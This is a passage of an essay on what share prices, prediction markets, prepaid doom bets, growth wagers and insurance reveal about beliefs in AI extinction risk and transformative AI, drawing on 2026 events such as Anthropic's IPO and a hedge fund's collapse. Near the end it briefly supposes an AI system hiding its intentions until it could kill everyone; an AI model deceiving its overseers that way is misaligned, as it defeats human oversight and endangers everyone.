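Investors with very different views of extinction risk could have accepted that price. One who thought the shares would be worth $92 if people survive, and saw a 10% chance that they would not, should have been willing to pay about $83, and so should one who saw no danger and thought the shares were worth $83. That $9 gap is small compared with how much investors disagreed about ordinary profits. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic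 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at $97.17.

Amodei promised that day to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. An investor who believed him should have allowed for delays that would cost Anthropic revenue. The shares fell over the following days, but the fall can't safely be attributed to the promise. Doubts about AI's prospects had driven American indexes to seven-month lows on the day of the listing, and many other technology shares also fell.

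On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its shares jumped 31%. Anthropic's shares did not rally. The next day they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below their $83 IPO price, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

Analysts blamed the fall on the high valuation (about 40 times the past year's sales), the cost of data centres, sales by insiders and competition from cheaper open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the listing. None of these explanations involves catastrophe. But Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, also warned that a slowdown in building data centres would reduce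 Anthropic's future revenue and therefore its value. The slowdown that Amodei had called for in September could have the same effect.

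## Prediction markets, private bets and insurance on AI outcomes

AI companies' share prices moved for so many reasons in 2026 that nobody could isolate the effect of fears of catastrophe. A contract that pays only if a stated AI event happens should be easier to interpret. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, sell such contracts for real money, while Manifold offers them in a play currency called mana.

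### How a contract gets its price

A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so a trader who offers to sell "no" at 37.3 cents is in effect offering to buy "yes" at 62.7 cents. The probability a site displays is usually between the best price for buying "yes" and the best price for selling it.

In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion. This was the midpoint between the 68.3 cents it cost to buy "yes" and the 62.7 cents it could be sold for. For a valuation between $2 and $2.25 trillion, the site displayed 7%, but "yes" cost 11.1 cents and could be sold for only 3.2. Someone who believed the chance was anywhere from 4% to 10% would have had no reason to trade. For unlikely events, the gap between the buying and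 selling prices can be larger than the displayed probability.

These are some of the contracts on AI. The prices come from different dates in 2025 and 2026.

| Event | Platform | Price of "yes" | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | Polymarket | 85% | $1.82 million |
| OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% | $810,000 (all deadlines) |
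| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 16% | $78,000 |
| A major AI company pauses research for safety reasons before 2027 | Kalshi | 13% | $27,000 |
| The AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | 6% | – |
| AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | Manifold | 5% | 605 mana |
| A rogue AI kills at least a million people before 2050 | Manifold | 36% | 338 mana |

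Most of the money bet on AI outcomes is on questions that have little to do with transformative AI. In markets on the "best AI model", the winner is the model at the top of the Arena text leaderboard, as DeFi Rate explains, and some model will be at the top even if AI stops improving. Bets on a single OpenAI model release came to nearly $10 million in one week, according to The Information.

The AGI contracts depend on what OpenAI announces. Kalshi's rule, quoted in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, requires only that OpenAI announce it has attained AGI. Polymarket's rule, quoted in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, accepts an announcement from any official OpenAI representative. Neither rule includes a test of ability or a threshold for economic growth. "Yes" could therefore pay out while the economy grows at its usual 2.5%, and it would not pay out just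 because Google built AGI first. A 44% chance of an announcement before 2030 is compatible with the LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for a much more demanding kind of AGI.

The pause contract is also much broader than its name suggests. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays "yes" holders if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. OpenAI's pause in late September 2026 seems to qualify. The payment would be the same whether one company stopped a single training run for a week or all AI work halted worldwide. Kalshi also bars the four companies' employees, and anyone else with relevant inside information, from trading this contract, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The ban protects other traders, but it excludes the people who know most about whether a pause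 is coming.

On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) described the price as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds". AI shares fell steeply the next month. A fall like that counts as a burst only if it meets the contract's definition, which may differ a lot from what an investor means by the word.

The two Manifold questions come closest to covering catastrophe, but hardly anyone has traded them. The total bet on each was less than the 1,000 mana Manifold offers a new user. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* also excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them. If a company released a model despite its own safety team's warnings and a million people died, the question might not resolve to "yes".

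Someone also has to decide the outcome of each bet. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026) argues that this works most of the time, because the currency loses value if people stop trusting the votes. But it also lists a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. Voters would probably find it harder to agree on whether an AI had gone rogue.

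### Why an extinction contract costs nothing

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes a bet that the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. They could bet on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Anyone who bet on the whole world could not have collected even if they were right, because they would have been dead.

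Suppose traders see a chance *e* that AI kills everyone before a contract's deadline, and a chance *s* of a catastrophe that people survive. Ignore interest, and assume that a dollar is equally valuable in every future with survivors. Cash is useless after extinction too, so traders need only compare the contract with cash in the futures where people survive. A contract that pays in either kind of catastrophe is then worth

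price of "yes" = s / (1 − e)

A contract that pays only if AI causes human extinction has a price of zero, whether traders put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, because nobody would be left to collect. If a $1 contract also covers catastrophes that people survive, and traders see a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a survivable catastrophe, the price is 5.6 cents (5% divided by the 90% chance of avoiding extinction), although traders see a 15% chance of catastrophe overall. If the chance of extinction rises to 50% and the other stays at 5%, the price is still only 10 cents. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* made this point about that market. He expected that in most futures where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so he saw the question as really about the narrower case in which hundreds of millions die and Manifold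 can still settle its bets.

Manifold's questions about extinction nevertheless trade well above zero. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* suggests that their prices behave more like opinion polls, and a reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls". A user who buys "yes" to express alarm loses only mana, Manifold's play money. Even with real money, a trader might pay 2 cents in the hope of selling for 5 cents once other people get more frightened, although the last buyer would have nobody to sell to. Such trades would make the price reflect how frightened people were likely to become.

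Traders can get around the problem by betting on a related question that can be settled. Kendiukhov created a question on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Kalshi (2024) notified its regulator of a contract on whether anyone would mention existential AI risk at a White House briefing. Both can pay out on time, but they measure only what people say about the danger.

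Scrooge McDuck argues for starting with smaller disasters. In plagues, wars and financial crises, the frequency of events tends to fall in a regular way as they get bigger, so the market price of the risk of a small AI disaster might help estimate the chance of a huge one. But the estimate depends heavily on the rate of decline. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people is 10%. If the chance falls by about two thirds for each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of one that kills eight billion is around 0.005%. If it falls by about a third each time, the chance is around 0.6%, more than a hundred times higher. Smaller accidents are also a poor guide to the chance that a powerful AI system deliberately kills everyone, because that would not just be a larger accident.

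### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys "no" at 97 cents on a question that closes in four years will make 3 cents if she is right, a return of about 0.76% a year. The same 97 cents would grow to about $1.13 over the same period in a bank account that paid 4% a year.

Even a trader who is certain the event won't happen should pay at most 85.5 cents for "no" in this case, since 85.5 cents in the bank will also grow to $1 in four years. She therefore has no reason to push the price of "yes" below 14.5 cents, or below about 32 cents if the question closes in ten years. Because nobody profits by correcting the price, a few enthusiasts can keep it well above the probability of a very unlikely event.

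The problem disappears if the platform pays the going interest rate on money tied up in bets. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, and Manifold has lent its users mana at no interest.

Small markets discourage sceptics even when the return is good. Polymarket's question about an AGI announcement before 2027 had about $9,000 of liquidity (money in other traders' open offers). Someone who managed to buy $9,000 of "no" at 84 cents would make about $1,700 if they were right, which is little for an analyst who would need weeks to study the question properly.

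In an extinction market, these two distortions affect the price in opposite directions. A "yes" payout would be useless after extinction, which should drive the price of "yes" to zero, but the traders who would push it there can earn more elsewhere. A price of 5% could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet that works even if one of them expects everyone to die. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If unaligned AI (AI that humans do not control) has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky pays him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

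For Caplan, this is a loan that doubles in 13 years, so it earns 2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year after inflation. Suppose first that neither man can borrow or lend anywhere else, and that each values a dollar in 2030 as much as one today. If the chance of doom is p, Yudkowsky gets $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p). He expects to gain if he thinks p is above 50%, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is below 50%. If both discount the future by 2% a year, the $200 is worth only about $155 today and the break-even probability falls to 35%.

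Two later bets use the same structure over much shorter periods. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a 2024 bet in which Vasco Grilo paid €10,000 to Greg Colbourn, an AI activist. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. In April 2026, Colbourn accepted $250 from Caplan and promised to pay $500 in 2030, also adjusted for inflation.

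| Bet | Length | Real interest rate per year | Dividing line, no discounting | Dividing line, 2% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.7 years | 21% | 50% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | 3.7 years | 21% | 50% | 46% |

A 50% chance of doom is about 5% a year if spread over 13 years and about 17% a year if spread over 3.7 years. Colbourn accepted much worse terms than Yudkowsky did, so he seems to have been much more alarmed.

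However, the dividing line assumes that neither side can borrow or lend elsewhere. Caplan sees his bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. If they do, he earns more from Yudkowsky than from a bond. If everyone dies, both are worthless. The chance of extinction therefore doesn't affect his choice, just as it doesn't affect an investor's choice between shares and bonds. Even someone who thought extinction quite likely could take Caplan's side, provided they were going to save the $100 anyway.

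The probability of doom cancels out for the pessimist too. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and doom would free him from either debt. He should then prefer the bank, however worried he is. We can infer from such a bet at most that the pessimist has no cheaper loan or has some other reason to accept.

Colbourn told readers that banks had refused him a mortgage because he had no stable income, regardless of his assets. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but he feared that the rate would rise and that he might lose the collateral. His main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. Grilo sent the €10,000 straight to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and Colbourn thought the money would be far more useful to PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much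 in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and he estimated a roughly 50% chance that he would never have to repay.

### Trust, collateral and the shortage of pessimists

The optimist in these bets has to trust the pessimist to repay, even though the pessimist expects to be dead by then. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten*, about a wager on nuclear war, mentions how many people have reneged on bets of this kind. Grilo allowed for this risk when he was promised double his money. He thought shares would return about 5% a year, or 20% over the whole period, so the bet was worth accepting if he expected to get at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected to get 90%.

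Collateral would protect the optimist but remove most of the benefit to the pessimist. If a woman who expects doom receives $10,000 but has to lock $20,000 in escrow as security, she has $10,000 less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. Yudkowsky made this argument in the discussion of Grilo's bet. A prepaid bet helps a pessimist only if she can repay from something she could not have spent in time, such as future wages or a house she doesn't want to sell. Colbourn considered using his house as security but had heard that such a contract would probably be unenforceable.

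Several people wanted to bet against Colbourn anyway. Offers in the discussion ranged from $100 to six figures, and he was willing to go up to $250,000. He was negotiating with a couple of people over sums similar to Grilo's, but they struggled to find a way to guarantee repayment. So part of the reason few bets were completed is that they are hard to enforce.

Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that in nine years nobody except Colbourn had tried to make the same bet with him as Yudkowsky had. This may be because most pessimists put the chance of doom by 2030 well below a half, as most of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts presumably do. Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. But someone can have good reason to fear a 10% chance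 of extinction this century without having any reason to pay 21% interest.

### Bets that both sides can collect

Other bets are about economic growth rather than extinction. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. A rebound from a deep recession would not count, because output is compared with its previous peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

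At these odds, MacAskill's side should think the chance is at least 20%, and Moll's side should think it is at most 20%. The bet's condition is much closer to transformative AI than an announcement by OpenAI is, though 15% growth for a single year is half the 30% in Chow and colleagues' definition. A 20% chance of 15% growth is very high compared with the forecasts of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, who typically expected 3.3% growth even if AI progressed rapidly.

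The bettors rely on each other's reputations instead of putting money in escrow, so they lose no interest while they wait. Moll and MacAskill's part of the bet ($40,000 against $10,000) also avoids one problem with betting on a boom. If MacAskill wins, the money goes to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, and the charity might value it as much in a boom as now.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which the value of money matters much more. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. If a dollar is worth the same to him in every outcome, Karnofsky should accept when he thinks the chance of either extreme is above one in six, or about 17%.

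But suppose his own consumption moves with world output and his γ (aversion to uneven consumption) is 1. A dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to him after the boom and twice as much after the collapse. Ignoring ordinary growth, the bet would be worth taking if he put the chance of winning at 44% or more and expected only the boom, but 9% would be enough if he expected only the collapse. One can't tell what probability his bet implies without knowing which outcome he thinks more likely. The risk of extinction doesn't affect the calculation, since the stakes are void if either man dies.

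A bet can also serve as insurance. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one of the two bettors, Remmelt, expects a crash by 2029 and calls his side a hedge. If he wins, he intends to spend the money on organising communities to resist the weakened AI companies. He might reasonably accept poor odds, because he would be paid when the money was most useful to him.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

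Some forecasting methods do not depend on observing the outcome. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders bet on what probability people in 2023 should have given an AI catastrophe. A poll of experts in 2100 will settle the question, and traders put the answer at 38%. This allows for the possibility that the danger was real and humanity was lucky. However, traders must wait until 2100 to receive their mana, Manifold's play money, and the poll will include only survivors.

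Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in 2021, can score forecasts right away, before the outcome is known. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each member earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to study the same evidence carefully, her best guess about its answer is usually her own best guess about the truth. In a test on questions that were soon resolved, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as forecasters paid for being right. In another test, two groups of superforecasters gave similar estimates of how many Covid deaths various policies would prevent.

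The method fails if forecasters expect the other group to share a bias. Someone who believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, but expects the others to answer 5%, earns more by answering 5%. The choice of the other group can also largely determine the result. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks that used reciprocal scoring, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%, even after the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments. Regardless of their own beliefs, a newcomer paid to match the superforecasters should therefore answer well below 1%, and one paid to match the specialists should answer about 3%.

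Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used a method that selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the whole group predicts, and the method correctly selects it. Across several sets of questions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It works when a minority knows the answer and also knows that most people don't. AI safety researchers might be such a minority, but a confidently mistaken group that expected to be outnumbered would produce the same pattern of answers and predictions.

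### Insurance against AI losses

Insurers have to pay when they misjudge a risk, and in 2025 several took steps to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to many American insurers, wrote optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them then.

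Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover companies against claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% in its first tests to 85%.

Insurers can refuse to cover a risk even when they think it is unlikely. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The expected total loss is $100 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, the total will rarely exceed $130 million, and an insurer can safely charge slightly more than $100 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected total is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. An insurer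 would have to keep about $10 billion available. If its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium would be $600 million, six times the expected loss.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon described a very similar problem to the Financial Times. He said insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Someone who divided the $600 million premium by the $10 billion payout would estimate the chance of the failure at 6%, when it was really 1%.

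Anthropic's warning that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic incident concerns the same sort of loss, one that could bankrupt the insurer but leave many survivors able to sue. An insurer could sell cover against extinction for a dollar a year because it would never have to pay a claim, but a customer who understood the policy would not buy it even at that price.

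## Why traders who disagree do not close the gap

An investor who thinks transformative AI is near can bet on it without a dedicated contract, by taking out a long loan, betting against government bonds or buying AI shares. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that either AI timelines were long or the bond market was wrong, and pointed out that anyone who believed the market was wrong could profit from its error. If enough people had tried, their trades should have pushed interest rates up until there was little left to gain.

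To estimate that at least $1 trillion was available, Chow and colleagues calculated how much value US Treasuries would lose if yields rose. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, and a rise of one percentage point in yields lowers the value of the average Treasury by about 4%. A rise of three points, roughly what their model predicts if transformative AI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, would therefore cost bondholders about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of this loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to maturity, the only ones they counted.

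### Three trades and their deadlines

Someone who expects either extinction or enormous wealth can borrow for a long time at a fixed rate. Chow and colleagues suggest giving the borrowed money to causes such as AI safety research, which they call "impatient philanthropy". Suppose a woman borrows $100,000 for 30 years at 3% above inflation and repays about $5,100 a year. If AI kills everyone after five years, she will have repaid about $25,500. If it does so after ten years, she will have repaid $51,000, and if it never does, $153,000. The plan can work without anyone else agreeing with her about AI, but extinction, or a boom that makes the debt trivial, has to come before she has made most of the repayments.

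A trader who bets against long-term bonds, by selling borrowed ones, profits when other investors change their minds. A bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years costs $41.20 at a yield of 3%. If the yield rises to 4% the next day, the price falls by about a quarter, to $30.83.

Waiting costs money because the bond becomes more valuable as its payment date approaches. Suppose the trader earns 2% a year on the cash from the sale, after paying a fee to the bond's owner. Her result depends on when yields rise and whether she can hold on until they do:

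| What happens to yields | Cost of buying the bond back | Cash from the sale, with interest | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to 4% at once | $30.83 | $41.20 | +$10.37 |
| Stay at 3% for five years, then rise to 4% | $37.51 | $45.49 | +$7.98 |
| Stay at 3% for five years, and she gives up just before the rise | $47.76 | $45.49 | −$2.27 |
| Fall to 2% over five years, and she gives up just before the rise | $60.95 | $45.49 | −$15.46 |

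A trader who can wait loses only about a quarter of her profit by being five years too early. But in the last row, a trader who had put up only $14 of her own money for each bond would lose all of it. Her lender would close the position before then, so she would gain nothing when yields rose.

Chow and colleagues calculate that a rise in yields of three percentage points would take 60% off the value of a fund that holds long inflation-linked bonds. That is too high, because each further point takes less off the price. A bond that makes a single payment after 20 years loses about 44% of its value when its yield goes from 2% to 5%.

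AI shares have no expiry date, but they pay only if listed companies earn more than investors already expect, and if other investors notice before the owner has to sell. Options add a deadline. Suppose a share costs $100, and an option to buy it for $200 within the next five years costs $10. If the share reaches $500 in year four, the option's owner makes $290. If it stays below $200 for those five years and reaches $500 in year nine, she loses her $10, while someone who held the share makes $400.

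### What believers in extinction and in a boom can win

Suppose a bet against a bond gains $10 if yields jump while markets are still working, and loses $2 if nothing happens. A trader sees a 40% chance that AI kills everyone without warning, a 5% chance that fear of extinction spreads among investors first, and a 55% chance that nothing happens. The bet neither gains nor loses money if extinction is sudden, so she would expect to lose 60 cents on average (0.05 × $10 − 0.55 × $2). If she believed the 40% was the chance of a boom that other investors would notice, she would expect to gain $3.40.

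Chow and colleagues accept that a catastrophe might come before market prices correct. They argue that this is a reason to refuse the bet only for someone who expects AI to become deadly very suddenly and also doubts that investors would see it coming. The second condition is fairly easy to meet, since anyone considering the bet already thinks investors have missed something enormous. Even if investors did become afraid before the catastrophe, a trader would have only the time left before it to enjoy her winnings.

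A trader who bets on an AI boom can collect her winnings, but perhaps only when she no longer needs the money. If her income has risen tenfold by then and her aversion to uneven consumption (γ) is 1, a $10 payoff will be worth only as much to her as $1 is today, and the bet becomes a bad one. She avoids this problem if bond yields jump years before incomes do.

Some believers expect money to matter more after AI arrives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that the next five years might be her last years of work. Someone who expects to lose their wages can hold AI shares as savings for the rest of their life. People who fear losing their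 jobs to AI therefore have a much stronger reason to trade than people who fear extinction.

### A hedge fund built on short timelines

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI within years, and started a hedge fund with the same name. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that prices did not yet reflect AGI because few people took the idea seriously, though he said he might be wrong. Chow and colleagues had thanked him for his comments on their 2023 post, but his fund invested mainly in shares and options of companies that would supply an AI boom, such as chipmakers, data-centre operators and power companies. He also bet against industries he expected to fall behind.

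The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. It began with less than $1 billion and had reportedly reached about $45 billion by the start of July 2026, according to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*. But Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) gives its earlier size only as more than $20 billion.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner had increased his bets by borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own money. At three dollars, a 25% fall in the value of its holdings would have wiped out the fund. In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and several of the fund's main holdings fell by half or more. Banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise cash, which lowered their prices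 further and led the banks to demand even more. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run.

Other traders made the fund's losses worse. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) says investors had been studying the fund's quarterly filings for ideas. Roytburg reports that rivals worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares because they expected it to have to sell. On 30 July, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed holdings at over 10% below market value, and the fund lost 67% that month.

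Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the obstacles that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. One of them is that clients withdraw their money before a bet pays off. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* describes how Michael Burry's clients wanted their money back before his bet against the housing market had paid off, and how he stopped them from taking it. PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* reports that many of Aschenbrenner's investors had agreed to lock up their money for years, which largely protected him from this problem. His lenders, however, had not agreed to keep lending. JPMorgan later stopped lending to the fund altogether, and the investment bank Jefferies had already turned it away because of concerns about its hedging.

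The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that companies are still building the data centres Aschenbrenner predicted, and that some of the shares recovered right after he sold. If he was right about what the shares were worth, his forced sales pushed prices further from that value. A trader without loans could have waited, but would have earned much less in the good months. Despite its losses in July, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*.

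The fund's official filings (13Fs) show how much its public bets shrank. At the end of March, the fund reported 42 positions worth $13.7 billion (Protos, *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up*, 2026). Six months later, it reported nine, worth about $1.58 billion (Singh, *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, 2026). About $1.04 billion of that was the value of shares the fund had options to buy, so the options themselves may have been worth far less. The largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, a data-centre company whose shares fell 58% in October. The filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them by then. These filings also leave out bets against shares, private holdings and shares listed abroad.

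These results are weak evidence about AI timelines. Someone who expected companies to spend heavily on AI but did not expect AGI could have bought the same chipmakers and made the same profit. Trading with borrowed money also makes it hard to tell insight from luck in a record this short.

### How little one opinion moves a price

Market prices reflect traders' opinions, weighted by their wealth and willingness to take risks. Suppose a claim pays $1 if AI reaches some milestone within five years, everyone has a γ of 1, and the milestone would not change total wealth. Ignoring interest, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If investors with $17 trillion see a 2% chance and a fund with $45 billion sees a 50% chance, the claim costs about 2.1 cents. Even if the fund took four times as much risk with each dollar, the price would rise only to about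 2.5 cents.

Traders who are right get richer, so their opinions gain weight in market prices. This improves prices most for events that happen often, such as changes in interest rates. Transformative AI would arrive only once, and a fund that bets on it too early can lose its influence before AI arrives, as the fund Situational Awareness lost most of its influence in July.

An investor can be convinced that a share is too cheap and still have good reason not to put everything into it, as the fund's stake in Anthropic shows. Aschenbrenner called the company "shockingly cheap" in his November letter to investors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). His fund predicts that by the end of 2027 Anthropic will be earning revenue at a yearly rate of between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion. Analysts expect about $130 billion over the whole of 2027, which is not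 directly comparable but suggests a very large disagreement. Yet the fund's stake of around $5 billion was about 0.3% of the company's value at its listing, and Bloomberg reports that the fund may reduce it as it rebalances its portfolio.

Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because some people who expect very powerful AI are extremely rich. In November, Elon Musk agreed with Aschenbrenner's predictions about superintelligence, but warned that "the exact timing of investment decisions matters immensely". People like Musk also hold much of their wealth in shares of companies they run, some of which they would have to sell or borrow against to make a large bet on bonds.

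Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their clients often compare them with an index. Suppose a manager sees a 5% chance each year of an AI disaster and keeps a fifth of her fund in cash that earns 4%. If the index rises by 15% a year, after three years it will be up 52% and her fund about 44%. She thinks there is an 86% chance that no disaster will happen in those three years, and if none does, her clients may well leave. Their pressure gives her a reason to own what everyone else owns, whatever she believes. But it does not stop wealthy individuals from trading with their own money, so it can explain the gap only if those individuals are too few or too cautious to close it.

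### Early insight and early 2020

The best argument for trusting prices is that a market doesn't need most investors to be well informed. A few who understand something early can become very rich, and their trades alert others to it. Graham Duncan, who invests in Aschenbrenner's fund and advises it, told Goldman about an example from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful and cheap AI model and many investors sold AI shares. Aschenbrenner's team had been following DeepSeek, thought the sellers were overreacting and bought. An analyst at a large technology fund reportedly said, "Leopold says it's fine," and the fund then decided not to sell.

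Prices have sometimes revealed facts that officials had not announced. Chow and colleagues mention that investors seem to have identified the company responsible for the Challenger space shuttle disaster before definitive information was public. After hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, lithium producers' shares rose by 461%, while shares in companies producing other materials that might have been in the bombs were flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, concluded from this that the bombs contained lithium. He was right, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper.

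In both examples, somebody already knew the answer or could work it out from existing evidence, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues themselves would like to see research testing how well markets forecast the distant future.

Aschenbrenner's essay compares AI with Covid in early 2020, when he thought only a few people understood how fast the virus would spread. "All I could do is buy masks and short the market," he wrote. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 still reached a record high on 19 February, then fell 34% in less than five weeks. If investors had seen even a 20% chance of that fall, the index should have been about 7% lower in February, unless they had good news to offset it.

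Limits to arbitrage can't easily explain this mistake. A trader who bet against shares in early February could use ordinary options, had to wait only a few weeks for the profit, and could expect to live to spend it. Many investors must have been too inattentive or found a global shutdown too strange to take seriously, and both could also be true of investors' response to AI.

Defenders of the market can reply that investors reacted to Covid only weeks late, whereas AI companies' leaders have warned about extinction for years. People also remember the warnings that came true, but a trader who had bet on a global crash during SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014 would have lost money both times. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August 2020, so an investor who had ignored Covid and held on would have lost nothing by then.

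Covid infections and deaths also provided new evidence every day, and prices fell once investors could see it. AI that gradually took over people's jobs would produce similar evidence, so I expect prices would adjust to it, perhaps late and suddenly. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could kill everyone might produce no such evidence.

### Insiders' own money

If people at AI companies believe what they say about the future, their finances might show it. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in his fund, which fits a sincere belief in an AI boom. After July, however, he told investors that the fund would accept volatility but never a risk to its survival, "even if we are totally wrong". Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner still hopes to borrow again, but less than before.

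Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds, the trade that Chow and colleagues recommend. Greg Colbourn took two of the prepaid bets on doom. Both men acted on their beliefs, but few such cases are public, and people who talk openly about these bets are probably unusual.

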